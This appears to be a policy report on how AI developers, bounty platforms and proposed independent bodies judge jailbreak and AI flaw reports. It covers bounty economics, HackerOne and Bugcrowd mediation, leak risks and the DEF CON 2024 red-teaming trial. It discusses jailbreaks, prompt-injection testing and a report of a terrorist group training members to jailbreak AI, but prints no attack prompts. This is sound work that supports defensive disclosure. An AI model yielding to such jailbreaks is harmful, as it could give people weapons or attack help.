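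In the model, a reporter spends time *t* looking for flaws and finds *D(t)* possible ones, of which a fraction *Φ* are real. She can then spend time *v* checking them, which lets her discard the false ones among those she has checked. She reports everything else. The company pays an average bounty *b* for each valid report, and her time is worth *W* per unit, so she gains

*b* × *Φ* × *D(t)* − *W* × (*t* + *v*)

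Checking only lowers her payoff. It doesn't make more of her findings real, and she loses nothing by sending in the false ones, so her best choice is *v* = 0.

The company pays for processing the findings that reporters don't check. In the paper's numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, any report costs 1 to process, a fifth of findings are real, and the company does best with a bounty of 2.07. If reporters send in 100 unchecked findings, 20 are real, so the company gains 200, pays 41.4 in bounties and spends 100 on processing, leaving 58.6. If reporters had checked everything, the company would have processed only the 20 real reports and kept 138.6.

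The example also suggests why a programme might close. At the same bounty, the company loses money once fewer than about 13% of reports are valid. The numbers are illustrative, but the share of valid reports at curl fell from above 13% to well below it.

Laszka and colleagues compare three policies that could make reporters check their reports more. The table shows how much more the company gains under each policy than with no policy, at the best setting they found.

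| Policy | What it does | Gain if all reporters check equally well | Gain if some are worse at checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | Admits only reporters with a high enough share of valid reports | 70% | 31% |
| Rate threshold | Limits how many reports each person may send | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | Raises the bounty, but deducts money for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

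The rate limit is the riskiest policy because a limit that is slightly too strict or too loose loses most of the benefit. The validation reward works best with a mixed group of reporters because each can decide how much checking is worth doing. None of the policies helps if the bounty is too low.

Programmes now use versions of all three. Node.js requires reporters to have a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of past accuracy, although newcomers may still send a few reports. Bugcrowd limits how many open reports a poor performer can have. In October 2026, Firedancer, a project that makes software for the Solana blockchain, went further than a deduction. According to Ng, anyone who wants a bounty must first destroy one SOL, the blockchain's currency, for each report, and doesn't get it back even if the report is a duplicate. Laszka and colleagues had thought charging reporters for processing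 would put off too many to be practical.

In the model, the company judges honestly, recognising and paying for every valid report it receives. If the company sometimes rejects valid reports, all three policies still reduce spam, but two of them also give the company more power over reporters. Under an accuracy threshold of 74%, the best setting in the first example, a reporter who sent 20 valid reports would be shut out if the company wrongly rejected six. Under a validation reward, a company that wrongly rejected a report would save the bounty and collect the deduction.

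Reviewers may also favour people they trust. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports about the same type of weakness that had received different verdicts, and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to get the better verdict. This suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because two reports can be worded alike and still describe different flaws.

### Whether reporters can punish a company that underpays

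Defenders of self-grading can argue that companies have a reason to judge fairly, because reporters leave those that treat them badly. In Laszka and colleagues' model, reporters spend less time on a programme when the bounty falls, and stop if it falls far enough. Maillart and colleagues, in a study that Laszka and colleagues cite, found that people on HackerOne tended to switch to newly launched programmes, where flaws were easier to find. Platforms also seem to worry about losing their best reporters. Bugcrowd cited a complaint from someone who had submitted reports for almost ten years and felt that their reports now got lost among AI slop. It then introduced a way for reporters with a good record to bypass the usual queue.

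A simple extension of the model shows that the threat of leaving works only if reporters can tell that they are being underpaid. In this extension, the company wrongly rejects a quarter of valid reports but still learns about the flaws and fixes them, so its average payment per valid report falls from 2.07 to about 1.55. If reporters notice, they spend about a third less time looking and find 20% fewer flaws, and the company ends up about 6% worse off than if it had paid in full. If they don't notice, they work as hard as before and the company ends up about 18% better off.

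Secrecy makes this hard to tell. In the private biology programmes, the NDAs stop participants from comparing their ratings.

Jailbreak reporters also have few other buyers. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can sometimes sell it elsewhere. Laszka and colleagues cite research which found that the black market paid much more than legitimate programmes and that government agencies made up a significant share of buyers. An honest reporter who thinks OpenAI has underpaid her for a jailbreak that works only on its models has nowhere else to sell it. She can only publish it, keep it to herself or stop looking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic has warned that, without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

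Some reporters may already be leaving. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe mostly critical reactions on the forum Hacker News to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, including complaints about the NDA and the lack of any recourse after a rejection. One user with a strong interest in the subject wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from forum comments how many skilled people stayed away. Even if many did, their absence would hurt only a developer that wanted more reports, so it would put little pressure on one that feared what the reports might reveal.

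### The danger of passing jailbreaks around

Every additional person who handles a working jailbreak could leak it. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so before the fix, the risk of a leak would be about 0.5% with five engineers and nearly 5% with fifty people across a developer, a platform and an outside panel. An organisation that judged reports for several developers would also hold working attacks on all their models, making it an attractive target for thieves.

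Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this danger is real, and point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI so they can use it to fix weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information of this kind. A judge of severity may not need the prompt, since a biologist would assess the model's answers. The answers can be dangerous too, so access to them has to stay limited, but an independent body could also restrict it to vetted experts.

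If no programme will judge a jailbreak report, the reporter may publish the jailbreak out of frustration or to force a quick fix, and then anyone can use it.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says that a disclosure programme is not the right solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers to collect reports through feedback tools in its products.

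This has some merit. If a model sometimes gives offensive answers, thousands of examples marked by ordinary users may help Google more than a single carefully documented report. A bounty team that expects a patch for each accepted report would also struggle with flaws that only retraining can reduce.

The argument is much weaker for a universal jailbreak. Google needs to know the method, but its feedback tools give users no way to describe it. Even if repairs take as long as Google says, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute, Google could judge a report, warn other developers and add monitoring in the meantime.

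Google's experience with its open-source bounty is a better argument for caution than the one Google gives. If automated submissions overwhelmed a programme for software flaws, which engineers can often test by running code, they might overwhelm a public jailbreak bounty more easily, because anyone could generate thousands of alarming transcripts that only an expert could assess. Google could limit that risk by requiring applicants to qualify, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their biology bounties.

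## Triage and mediation by bounty platforms

A bounty platform can filter the many reports a developer receives, and it gives reporters someone else to complain to. People who think this is enough assume that most bad rulings are mistakes, such as when an engineer misreads the steps to reproduce a flaw, confuses two similar reports, or forgets what the programme promised to pay. If so, platform staff should be able to spot these mistakes and persuade the client to correct them, because they didn't build the product and they see how other companies treat the same kind of flaw.

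How well a bounty platform can judge flaw reports depends on how much it can see, what it can do when a client refuses, and who funds it. HackerOne (2025) markets its triage service to clients as "An Extension of Your Security Team", which suggests a role closer to the client's staff than to a neutral referee.

### Who does what in platform triage

Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) describes nine triage steps. An engineer checks that the report is in scope, describes a real vulnerability and is not a duplicate. The engineer reproduces the flaw, asking the reporter for any missing steps, and takes a starting priority from the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy. The engineer then compares the flaw's impact with that of similar past submissions, discusses it with both sides and writes up the flaw for the client.

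Bugcrowd aims to look at a critical report within one business day and finish triage within two. For other reports the targets are three and seven days. Bugcrowd said in 2023 that it met its targets at least 99% of the time, not counting time spent waiting for either side. The client should then accept the report and pay within two weeks. If it doesn't, Bugcrowd follows up and may, in extreme cases, pause the programme.

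HackerOne sells triage as an optional extra. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent reviews each new report, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. It can pass the report to human staff, ask for more information, or close the report as a duplicate, informative, not applicable or spam. HackerOne says the agent can't override an analyst's judgment, but it can close a report before any analyst has read it.

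If the report passes screening, an analyst validates it, suggests a CVSS severity and proposes an award from the client's bounty table. The client then decides. The analyst's summary of the flaw and its impact goes only to the client, so a reporter can't quote it to argue that the client rated her finding too low.

HackerOne also publishes severity rules for kinds of flaws that often cause disputes. Its *Platform Standards* apply these rules by default, but a client can opt out in its settings, and any exception it documents on its policy page takes precedence.

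### What happens when a reporter asks for mediation

On HackerOne, a reporter starts mediation by pressing a button on the report and explaining the dispute. According to *Hacker Mediation*, HackerOne accepts complaints that a decision departs from broad industry standards or that a client broke a promise, for example by taking a website out of scope after someone reported a flaw in it.

Only people whose "signal" is above zero may ask for mediation. Signal is HackerOne's measure of how reliable someone's reports are, based on their average reputation points per report. A newcomer whose first report HackerOne closes as informative therefore can't ask for mediation on it. The threshold used to be one or more, but the current rule still excludes some of the people most likely to need help with an unfamiliar process.

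HackerOne first emails the client's security team and asks it to try to settle the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the report, the reporter and the client, and decides how far to escalate the dispute. Its customer success staff, who manage client accounts, may press the client, and the mediation team may bring everyone together to work out a result.

HackerOne's mediators have security analyst backgrounds, according to its *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. They read the report and the complaint, can ask the client to explain its decision, and can involve the triage team if the client pays for triage. HackerOne warns that its ability to help is limited when the client runs its own triage. In duplicate disputes, it no longer gives reporters access to the earlier report, citing security and privacy, so they have to rely on someone else's judgment that the two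 reports describe the same flaw.

Bugcrowd reporters can use Request a Response to ask for a reply or a fresh look at a decision. When the feature launched, Bugcrowd sent questions about rewards, priority, scope and duplicates to its own staff, while clients received only requests for updates and a general "other" category. The next step is a support ticket, after which Bugcrowd will explain or correct the decision. The table draws on Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* and the guides above.

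| | HackerOne mediation | Bugcrowd Request a Response |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Reporters with signal above zero | Reporters not banned from the platform or programme |
| Time limits | Within three months of closure; complaints about silence must wait seven days | None stated, but only reports in certain states qualify |
| Number of requests | One per report; HackerOne can withdraw the right from people who abuse it | Two over the life of a report, including withdrawn ones |
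| Expected response | Client asked to settle within three business days | 48 to 96 hours, as announced at launch |
| If the client won't move | Escalation, advice to the client, or payment from HackerOne's own fund | Advocacy with the client; Bugcrowd's own fund covers Bugcrowd's mistakes |

Neither platform claims the power to impose a severity rating on a client. An older version of HackerOne's mediation guide stated that it could not "override a security team's assessment". The current version omits that sentence but does not claim such a power.

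### What a platform can do without the power to overrule

HackerOne treats some client promises as binding. HackerOne's *(Best) Practice Makes Perfect*, written by its chief hacking officer, Chris Evans, describes a client that was surprised that a minor website fell under its main bounty table. The client could change the table for future reports but had to honour it for those already submitted. The two sides still disagreed about the severity of some reports and whether others were duplicates. They could not reach an agreement, and HackerOne paid the reporter more than $15,000 from its Make It Right fund, which is for reports it believes were mishandled.

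In another case, a reporter complained that a programme kept downgrading reports. HackerOne found that the programme had repeatedly rated them below industry standards and, after what Evans calls an extended period of education, persuaded it to correct the ratings. The reporter received about $10,000 more.

In a third case, HackerOne mistakenly warned a reporter for unsafe testing. When it found that the test was safe, it removed the warning, restored the reporter's reputation points and paid $1,500. A platform can correct such errors of its own without anyone's permission.

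HackerOne chose these examples to show mediation working, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works. They show that a dispute about a written promise is easier to win than one about severity, because a mediator can point to the text of the promise.

The fund also doesn't change the client's rating. Paying a reporter $15,000 makes up for her lost income, but the client's engineers may still treat the flaw as minor. The money may be most of what the reporter of an ordinary software bug wanted, but for a jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon, the rating matters far more than the reward.

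### Who pays the platform

Reporters normally pay nothing to use HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The client pays for the service and usually funds a separate pool for rewards.

HackerOne used to take a 20% commission on each bounty. In TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne chief policy officer who now runs the consultancy Luta Security, called this a "perverse incentive" because it gives the platform a reason to push prices up. Evans told TechTarget in 2022 that HackerOne had retired the commission six years earlier and that only a very small share of customers still paid it. Most now pay a subscription.

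HackerOne's list price on AWS Marketplace is $500,000 for 12 months, which clients can negotiate. Clients also pay an overage fee if rewards exceed the contracted amount, but the listing doesn't make clear whether HackerOne keeps any of it.

A commission on bounties gives a platform a weak incentive to side with the reporter in a severity dispute. Suppose a mediator persuaded a client to raise a bounty from $5,000 to $10,000. At a 20% commission, the platform would earn an extra $1,000. If the client also paid the platform $500,000 a year, a 0.2 percentage point increase in the chance of losing that client for a year would cancel the gain. Dropping the commission therefore removed a small incentive to side with reporters, while the much larger incentive to keep clients happy remained.

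Some platforms charge by the number of reports they triage. YesWeHack's *Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the European platform's price list for the British government, lists annual fees of £27,000 for up to 100 reports and £380,000 for up to 5,000, or £270 and £76 a report if the client uses the full allowance. YesWeHack takes no commission on rewards. AWS Marketplace's *Crowdsourced Security Platform for Pen Testing, Bug Bounty, and More* lists similar pricing for Bugcrowd's small disclosure programmes, at $3,588 for the first 15 submissions or $11,988 for the first 75. Bugcrowd gives its bounty prices only on request.

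| How the client pays | Pull on severity disputes | Pull on triage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on rewards | Towards the reporter, since higher awards bring higher fees | Towards accepting more reports |
| Flat subscription | Towards the client, who can cancel | Towards spending less time on each report |
| Fee for a set number of reports | Towards the client | Towards quick decisions within the allowance, but also towards more reports if clients then buy a larger one |

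The need to attract reporters gives platforms and their clients a reason to treat them fairly. HackerOne tells clients that programmes known for fair treatment and few mediations attract better people. But this incentive protects the best reporters more than others. Tommy DeVoss, who had earned more than $2 million on HackerOne, told TechTarget that mediation there "almost never solves anything". He said he could usually get help with his own problems because of who he was, and was setting up an advocacy group for people who couldn't.

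A platform may also have more at stake than its fee when the client is an AI developer. Bugcrowd names OpenAI first among its customers in its AWS listing, so losing OpenAI could make it harder to attract other clients.

### Published figures on mediation

Evans told TechTarget that HackerOne had ruled for reporters in 74% of valid mediation requests in 2022 up to that autumn, and at the same rate in 2021. DeVoss and several other reporters interviewed for the same article described mediation as slow, useless or biased towards clients.

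Both accounts could be true. Evans counted only requests that met HackerOne's conditions, and his definition of success included prompt payment and honoured promises as well as correct severity. If half of 100 valid requests concerned late replies and broken promises, and reporters won 48 of those 50, they would need to win only 26 of the 50 severity disputes to reach 74% overall. HackerOne did not give the number of requests or a breakdown by type, so outsiders cannot work out the success rate for severity disputes alone.

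By the time Evans spoke to TechTarget, HackerOne had paid out only $38,650 from the Make It Right fund in 2022, about two and a half times the single award of just over $15,000 described earlier. The total may have been small because clients usually corrected their mistakes, or because HackerOne seldom offered to pay.

Bugcrowd's guides describe its Make It Right fund and weekly quality checks on a sample of submissions, but they don't give a success rate for appeals. Neither company appears to publish separate figures for disputes about AI flaws.

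Satisfaction scores are weak evidence of how fairly platforms handle disputes. HackerOne asks reporters and clients to rate its triage from one to five, but its guide gives no results. On AWS Marketplace, HackerOne averages 4.5 out of 5 from 117 ratings and Bugcrowd 4.3 from 61. The written reviews come from both clients and reporters and mostly praise the software and the choice of programmes. One HackerOne client complained in October 2026 that triage often ran months past its deadlines, and a Bugcrowd user complained in March that staff downgraded P4 reports to P5, which takes away their points. Each is a single complaint, and a high average could easily coexist with unfair treatment of the few people who have a dispute.

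HackerOne issues public records for software vulnerabilities, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checks the CVSS values in them against its own. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports agreement on 140 of 176 individual values (79.5%). In one record, HackerOne rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low, while NIST rated both high because the description gave no reason to limit them. NIST sees only flaws that reached a public record, so the figure doesn't cover reports that a client or the platform wrongly closed.

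### Whether platform staff can judge AI flaws

Platforms have plenty of experience with some AI flaws. HackerOne said that 1,121 client programmes included AI in their scope in 2025, and that valid reports of prompt injection had risen 540%. Prompt injection suits platform triage fairly well because an engineer can set up two test accounts, run the attack fifty times and count the successes without access to the developer's systems.

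OpenAI triages reports to its Safety Bug Bounty itself instead of using Bugcrowd's triage service. According to Bugcrowd's 2023 guide, a handful of programmes do this for logistical or legal reasons, and Bugcrowd holds them to the same response times as its own staff. That requirement doesn't check whether a company's answer is right. If a reporter later opens a support ticket, she can't rely on the view of a Bugcrowd engineer who has already reproduced the attack.

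Some of OpenAI's rules would also be hard for a platform to apply. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a finding must be fixable through clear recommended steps, and OpenAI won't pay for suggestions for general product improvements. Bugcrowd could tell whether the reporter had proposed a fix, but it would need to know how OpenAI's products work to judge whether the fix was realistic.

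Platform staff are poorly placed to judge a model's answers about biology. They could check whether an attempt at OpenAI's private biology test followed the rules, but it takes a biologist to decide whether the answers were accurate and would help someone build a weapon. Bugcrowd lists AI, web and mobile apps, programming interfaces, hardware and cryptocurrency among its triage engineers' specialisms, but not biology. HackerOne's mediators are former security analysts and would have the same difficulty.

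A platform could hire biologists, much as Bugcrowd already assigns specialist groups to unusual products such as connected devices. But the developer would have to let them see the answers, which would increase the risk of a leak.

Claims about leaked data are hard to verify because a language model can invent a convincing customer record or internal document. If the alleged leak is between users, platform staff can test it by putting a random 16-character code in one test account and trying to extract it from another. With 36 possible letters and digits in each position, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ possible codes, so a model that returns the right one has almost certainly leaked it.

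Planted test codes don't work for information that was already inside the model or the company. OpenAI's safety bounty covers outputs that reveal proprietary information related to a model's reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI can plant a code there. Platform staff could ask the same question in many fresh chats and see whether the answer stays the same, but a model can also repeat something it made up. Only OpenAI can compare the output with the real information. A platform could improve on OpenAI grading its own reports if OpenAI let a platform analyst watch the comparison under a confidentiality agreement. Without that access, the platform would only be passing on OpenAI's answer.

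Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* describes how HackerOne's AI assistant uses Claude to cut validation from 20 minutes a report to five. Anthropic is therefore a supplier to HackerOne as well as a client. If HackerOne used that assistant on Anthropic's programmes, Claude could review reports about flaws in Claude. A reporter could fairly ask for a person or another company's model to check the result, though the arrangement wouldn't prove bias.

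### The safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne has done more to protect AI researchers from legal action than from unfair ratings. In January 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that clients can make not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules.

The need arose because earlier protections were written for conventional hacking. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who persuades a model to give dangerous advice may violate its terms of service without hacking into a computer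 system.

Under HackerOne's new safe harbor for AI testing, a company treats good-faith testing as authorised and agrees not to sue over it. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, the company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model could therefore authorise tests of its chatbot, but presumably couldn't give permission on behalf of the model's developer.

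HackerOne applies its safe harbour for conventional security research to new programmes by default, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research through their own terms and selection processes. Neither company replied to its request for comment.

The safe harbour can help a reporter gather evidence, because without fear of a lawsuit she can run an attack more often, try it on harder requests and show more clearly what an attacker would gain. But HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A company could authorise tests of its safeguards and still refuse to pay for any jailbreak they uncover. It could also accept a jailbreak and rate it as minor, because the safe harbour contains no severity scale or right of appeal.

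HackerOne says a company that has adopted the safe harbour should not decide alone whether research was done in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established best practice. A later disagreement doesn't allow the company to withdraw its promise not to sue. HackerOne has no equivalent rule for severity, so a client can still reject a reporter's rating of a flaw after mediation has failed.

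## Judgment by an independent body

A body that neither the developer nor the reporter controls could judge flaw reports, or at least give a second opinion, instead of a platform mediating them. Proposals differ mainly over whether this body should judge every report or only disputed ones, and over what happens when the developer disagrees with it.

### An outside expert who hears appeals

The most modest proposal, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, keeps the developer as the first judge. Each developer would publish its rubric in enough detail for a specialist, such as a biologist, to tell whether a report meets the standard for high severity. A reporter who disputed the developer's rating could ask an independent expert to apply the same rubric. The developer could override the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include the override in published statistics.

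Suppose a reporter gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and the developer rates the flaw as minor because it thinks textbooks contain the same information. The expert finds that the textbooks leave out two difficult steps and rates the flaw as high severity. If a senior manager overrides the expert, the reporter gains nothing, but the company's published count of overrides goes up by one.

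That count would mean little at a company with few appeals. If an honest developer has a 10% chance of overriding its expert in any appeal, it will override three or more times in ten appeals about 7% of the time, just by chance. It would almost never reach 30 overrides in 100 appeals. With only a handful of appeals a year, a company could therefore hide a few unfair overrides, or look unfair when it isn't. A single total also counts a dismissed weapons jailbreak the same as a dispute over a small reward. Developers could fix this by publishing the number of overrides at each severity level, which would not reveal any prompts.

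Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify who would choose the expert. If the developer chose the expert, one who often disagreed with it might not get more work.

### A panel that can recognise a flaw over the developer's objection

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) sets out a fuller appeal process. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so the developer first has to state both in the model card, the public document that describes a model. For example, the maker of a malware detector might state that the detector wrongly flags at most one harmless file in 1,000. The scope section mainly lists known problems that the developer can't or doesn't intend to fix within the next year.

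A report would then go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits sample inputs, the model's outputs and an argument that they contradict the model card. One sample is enough to submit.
2. The developer, or someone it authorises, checks that the samples support the claim, and rejects the report on technical grounds if they don't.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contradicts the stated intent. If the data are incomplete or flawed, it can ask for more or reject the report on statistical grounds.
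4. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.
5. If the developer claims that the reporter picked unrepresentative samples, the panel can ask it for data to prove this. The panel and the developer then decide together whether the data are too sensitive to show the reporter.
6. The panel either upholds the rejection or recognises the flaw, which should lead the developer to start work on it.

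The fifth step addresses one of the best arguments for letting developers judge reports about their own models, which is that only the developer can see its own logs. A company that says its filter blocks 99.5% of similar attacks would have to show its evidence to the panel, but not to the public.

Cattell and colleagues modelled the panel on CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known software vulnerabilities. CVE lets some organisations assign entries for their own products. The Apache Software Foundation does this for its open-source projects, and a reporter who disagrees can appeal to MITRE, which manages the catalogue. Cattell and colleagues go further, saying that the vendor should not have sole authority to recognise a flaw, and they expected this to be controversial.

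The panel could also look at problems the developer didn't anticipate. If a report concerns a use that the model card doesn't mention, the panel would ask whether the use is common, how serious and widespread the harm is, and what technical limits the developer faces. It could then recommend that the developer accept the report, change the model card or add temporary protections, or it could decide that the public should know about the problem. If many people asked a model medical questions, its developer couldn't avoid reports about bad medical advice by leaving medicine out of the card.

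The main weakness is that the panel judges the developer against a document the developer wrote. Reporters have little to contradict if a company claims little, and a company that lists jailbreaks as a known problem it can't fix could put them out of scope. Cattell and colleagues compared the detailed model card for Meta's Llama 2 with the card from Mistral, a French developer, and called Mistral's too sparse for their process. They also acknowledge that model cards have no common standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's appeal would avoid part of this problem if several developers adopted the same rubric.

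For most reports, the panel would decide only whether the report was valid. It would also weigh severity when a report fell outside the stated uses, and it would have no role in setting rewards.

### A clearinghouse that grades every report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse, rather than developers, to make the first judgment on jailbreak reports. The clearinghouse would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked. It would grade them on one rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check any model answers that seemed to meet the standard.

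The clearinghouse would then alert every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the flaw, after which the reporter could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

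An independent body would help most when one technique works on several companies' models, because the reporter would submit once instead of approaching each company. Ratings might still differ between models, since a more capable model can give more dangerous answers, but not because of who graded them.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a forerunner of this idea in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Their information clearinghouse would let AI developers, US agencies and other companies warn each other early about dangerous model capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want theirs to grade and reward reports.

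A clearinghouse could not force developers to fix flaws, even if it graded every report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it could give regulators a basis for compulsory deadlines, which would require a new law or regulation in most places.

### What CERT/CC does, and what FLARE-AI adds

Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC has taken reports of software vulnerabilities and helped the affected vendors fix them since 1988.

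Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a piece of networking code that 12 manufacturers use. She could write to all 12, but some might ignore her, and one might publish early and expose the others. CERT/CC can take her report, contact the manufacturers, and help them agree on how long to keep the flaw secret. It can publish an advisory once the fixes are out, so no single manufacturer can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

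CERT/CC coordinates the response and doesn't rule on rewards, so a reporter who thinks OpenAI should have paid her $5,000 instead of $500 can't appeal to it. She may still get a public record of the flaw from an organisation that doesn't work for the developer. Cattell and colleagues give an early example involving machine learning. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note informing Cylance's customers of the weakness in their antivirus software, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

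In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on AI flaw reporting, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that CERT/CC was one of only three that accept anonymous reports. It also accepts reports about any company's systems, while the developers they examined accept reports only about their own. But its form has 13 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, and AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about coordinators like CERT/CC.

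FLARE-AI is an online form that became available in July 2026. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the material as evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields, and the software produces a standard report to download or send to several developers, CERT/CC and incident databases at once.

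Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use early versions of FLARE-AI to report flaws they had already found. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI leaves each recipient to judge a report for itself, but their separate decisions could still help in a dispute. If one developer closed a report as informative and three others fixed the flaw after receiving the same report, the reporter would have good evidence that the first had underrated it.

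### A standing process in the US government

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a government process. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would run it with the National Security Agency (NSA). The paper appeared on 26 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable after the government's intervention.

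CAISI and the NSA would receive new jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. They would rate the severity, share the results across government and decide when public disclosure was safe. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

Government officials would consider the assessment but make their own decisions. They could have the developer patch a minor jailbreak, or cut off public access to the model for the worst ones. CNAS designed the process to help officials judge how worried to be, so it includes no bounty and no way for a reporter or developer to appeal the assessment.

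The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who decides | Can the developer ignore the ruling? | Who pays | Who sees dangerous material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's expert appeal | Developer, then an independent expert | Yes, if its leadership signs off and it counts the override in published statistics | Not specified | Developer and expert |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Clearinghouse, with outside specialists | Yes, unless a law sets deadlines for fixes | Developers fund the bounties | Clearinghouse, specialists, affected developers and parts of government |
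| Cattell and colleagues' panel | Developer, then the panel | It can't stop the panel recognising a flaw, but nothing forces it to make repairs | Not specified | Developer and panel |
| Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI, with CERT/CC | Each recipient for itself | There is no ruling | No reward | Recipients the reporter chooses, and vendors that CERT/CC contacts |
| CNAS's government process | CAISI and the NSA | Not safely, since the government can restrict the model | Government | Government assessors and developers they alert |

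### The trial at DEF CON in 2024

Cattell and colleagues planned to test their process in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The AI Village, the volunteer group that runs the conference's AI events, organised the test as Generative Red Team 2. The group's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* said that the model's vendor would accept or reject each report and that independent experts, acting as the root, would settle disputes. Its later guide, *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, gave the appeals role to the event's organisers.

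The targets were OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. The developers wrote a model card for the event with claims they knew were too ambitious. Participants had to find behaviour that contradicted the card or showed that it omitted something important.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event in which 495 participants prepared 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

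#### Who judged the reports

A "vendor panel" decided which reports justified changing the model card. Its members came from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety programme, UL Research Institutes. They had backgrounds in language models, AI safety, computer security and law, and people from Bugcrowd, the AI Village and the security start-up Dreadnode supported them.

Other volunteers acted as ombudspeople. They took the participants' side, explained what was wrong with a report and helped its author improve it so that the panel might accept it. They couldn't overrule the panel, so their role was closer to mediation than adjudication.

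McGregor and colleagues describe no appeals to the independent experts or rulings by them. The event therefore tested a well-staffed developer with good mediation, but not whether an independent panel can overrule a developer. The panel also had little reason to underrate reports, since the Allen Institute had invited the hackers to find flaws, and admitting one meant editing a document that it had made easy to contradict.

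#### How the panel reviewed a report

AI Village's *Rubric* listed three criteria for judging reports. Significance was whether the report showed a violation of the model card. Consistency was whether a published test already covered the behaviour, in which case the panel would want stronger proof. Evidence was whether the reporter had gathered enough data in a sound way.

The panel first checked each report quickly, then fully reviewed only those that passed. McGregor and colleagues compare the full review to a small peer review. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough, often with a standard reply. Later rejections were usually more specific.

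The most common reason for rejection was that the reporter had shown one example of a known kind of failure, not a systematic flaw. Suppose the card claims that a model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One bad answer in 20 questions would be little evidence against the claim, because a model that refused exactly 95% would give at least one about 64% of the time. Ten bad answers in 100 questions would be good evidence against it, because such a model would give ten or more only about 3% of the time.

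The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the panel only the failures. The panel still found some reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. An independent body would need the same kind of record, particularly if it had to decide whether a reporter or a developer had selected only the results that supported their case.

#### How the rules changed

The panel changed the rewards after half a day of judging. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced a tenfold rise to $500 for any report that justified a change to the model card, and a new $50 reward for a single prompt that produced a violation. The panel judged all the reports again under the new rules and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. It then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because people could easily produce large numbers of them.

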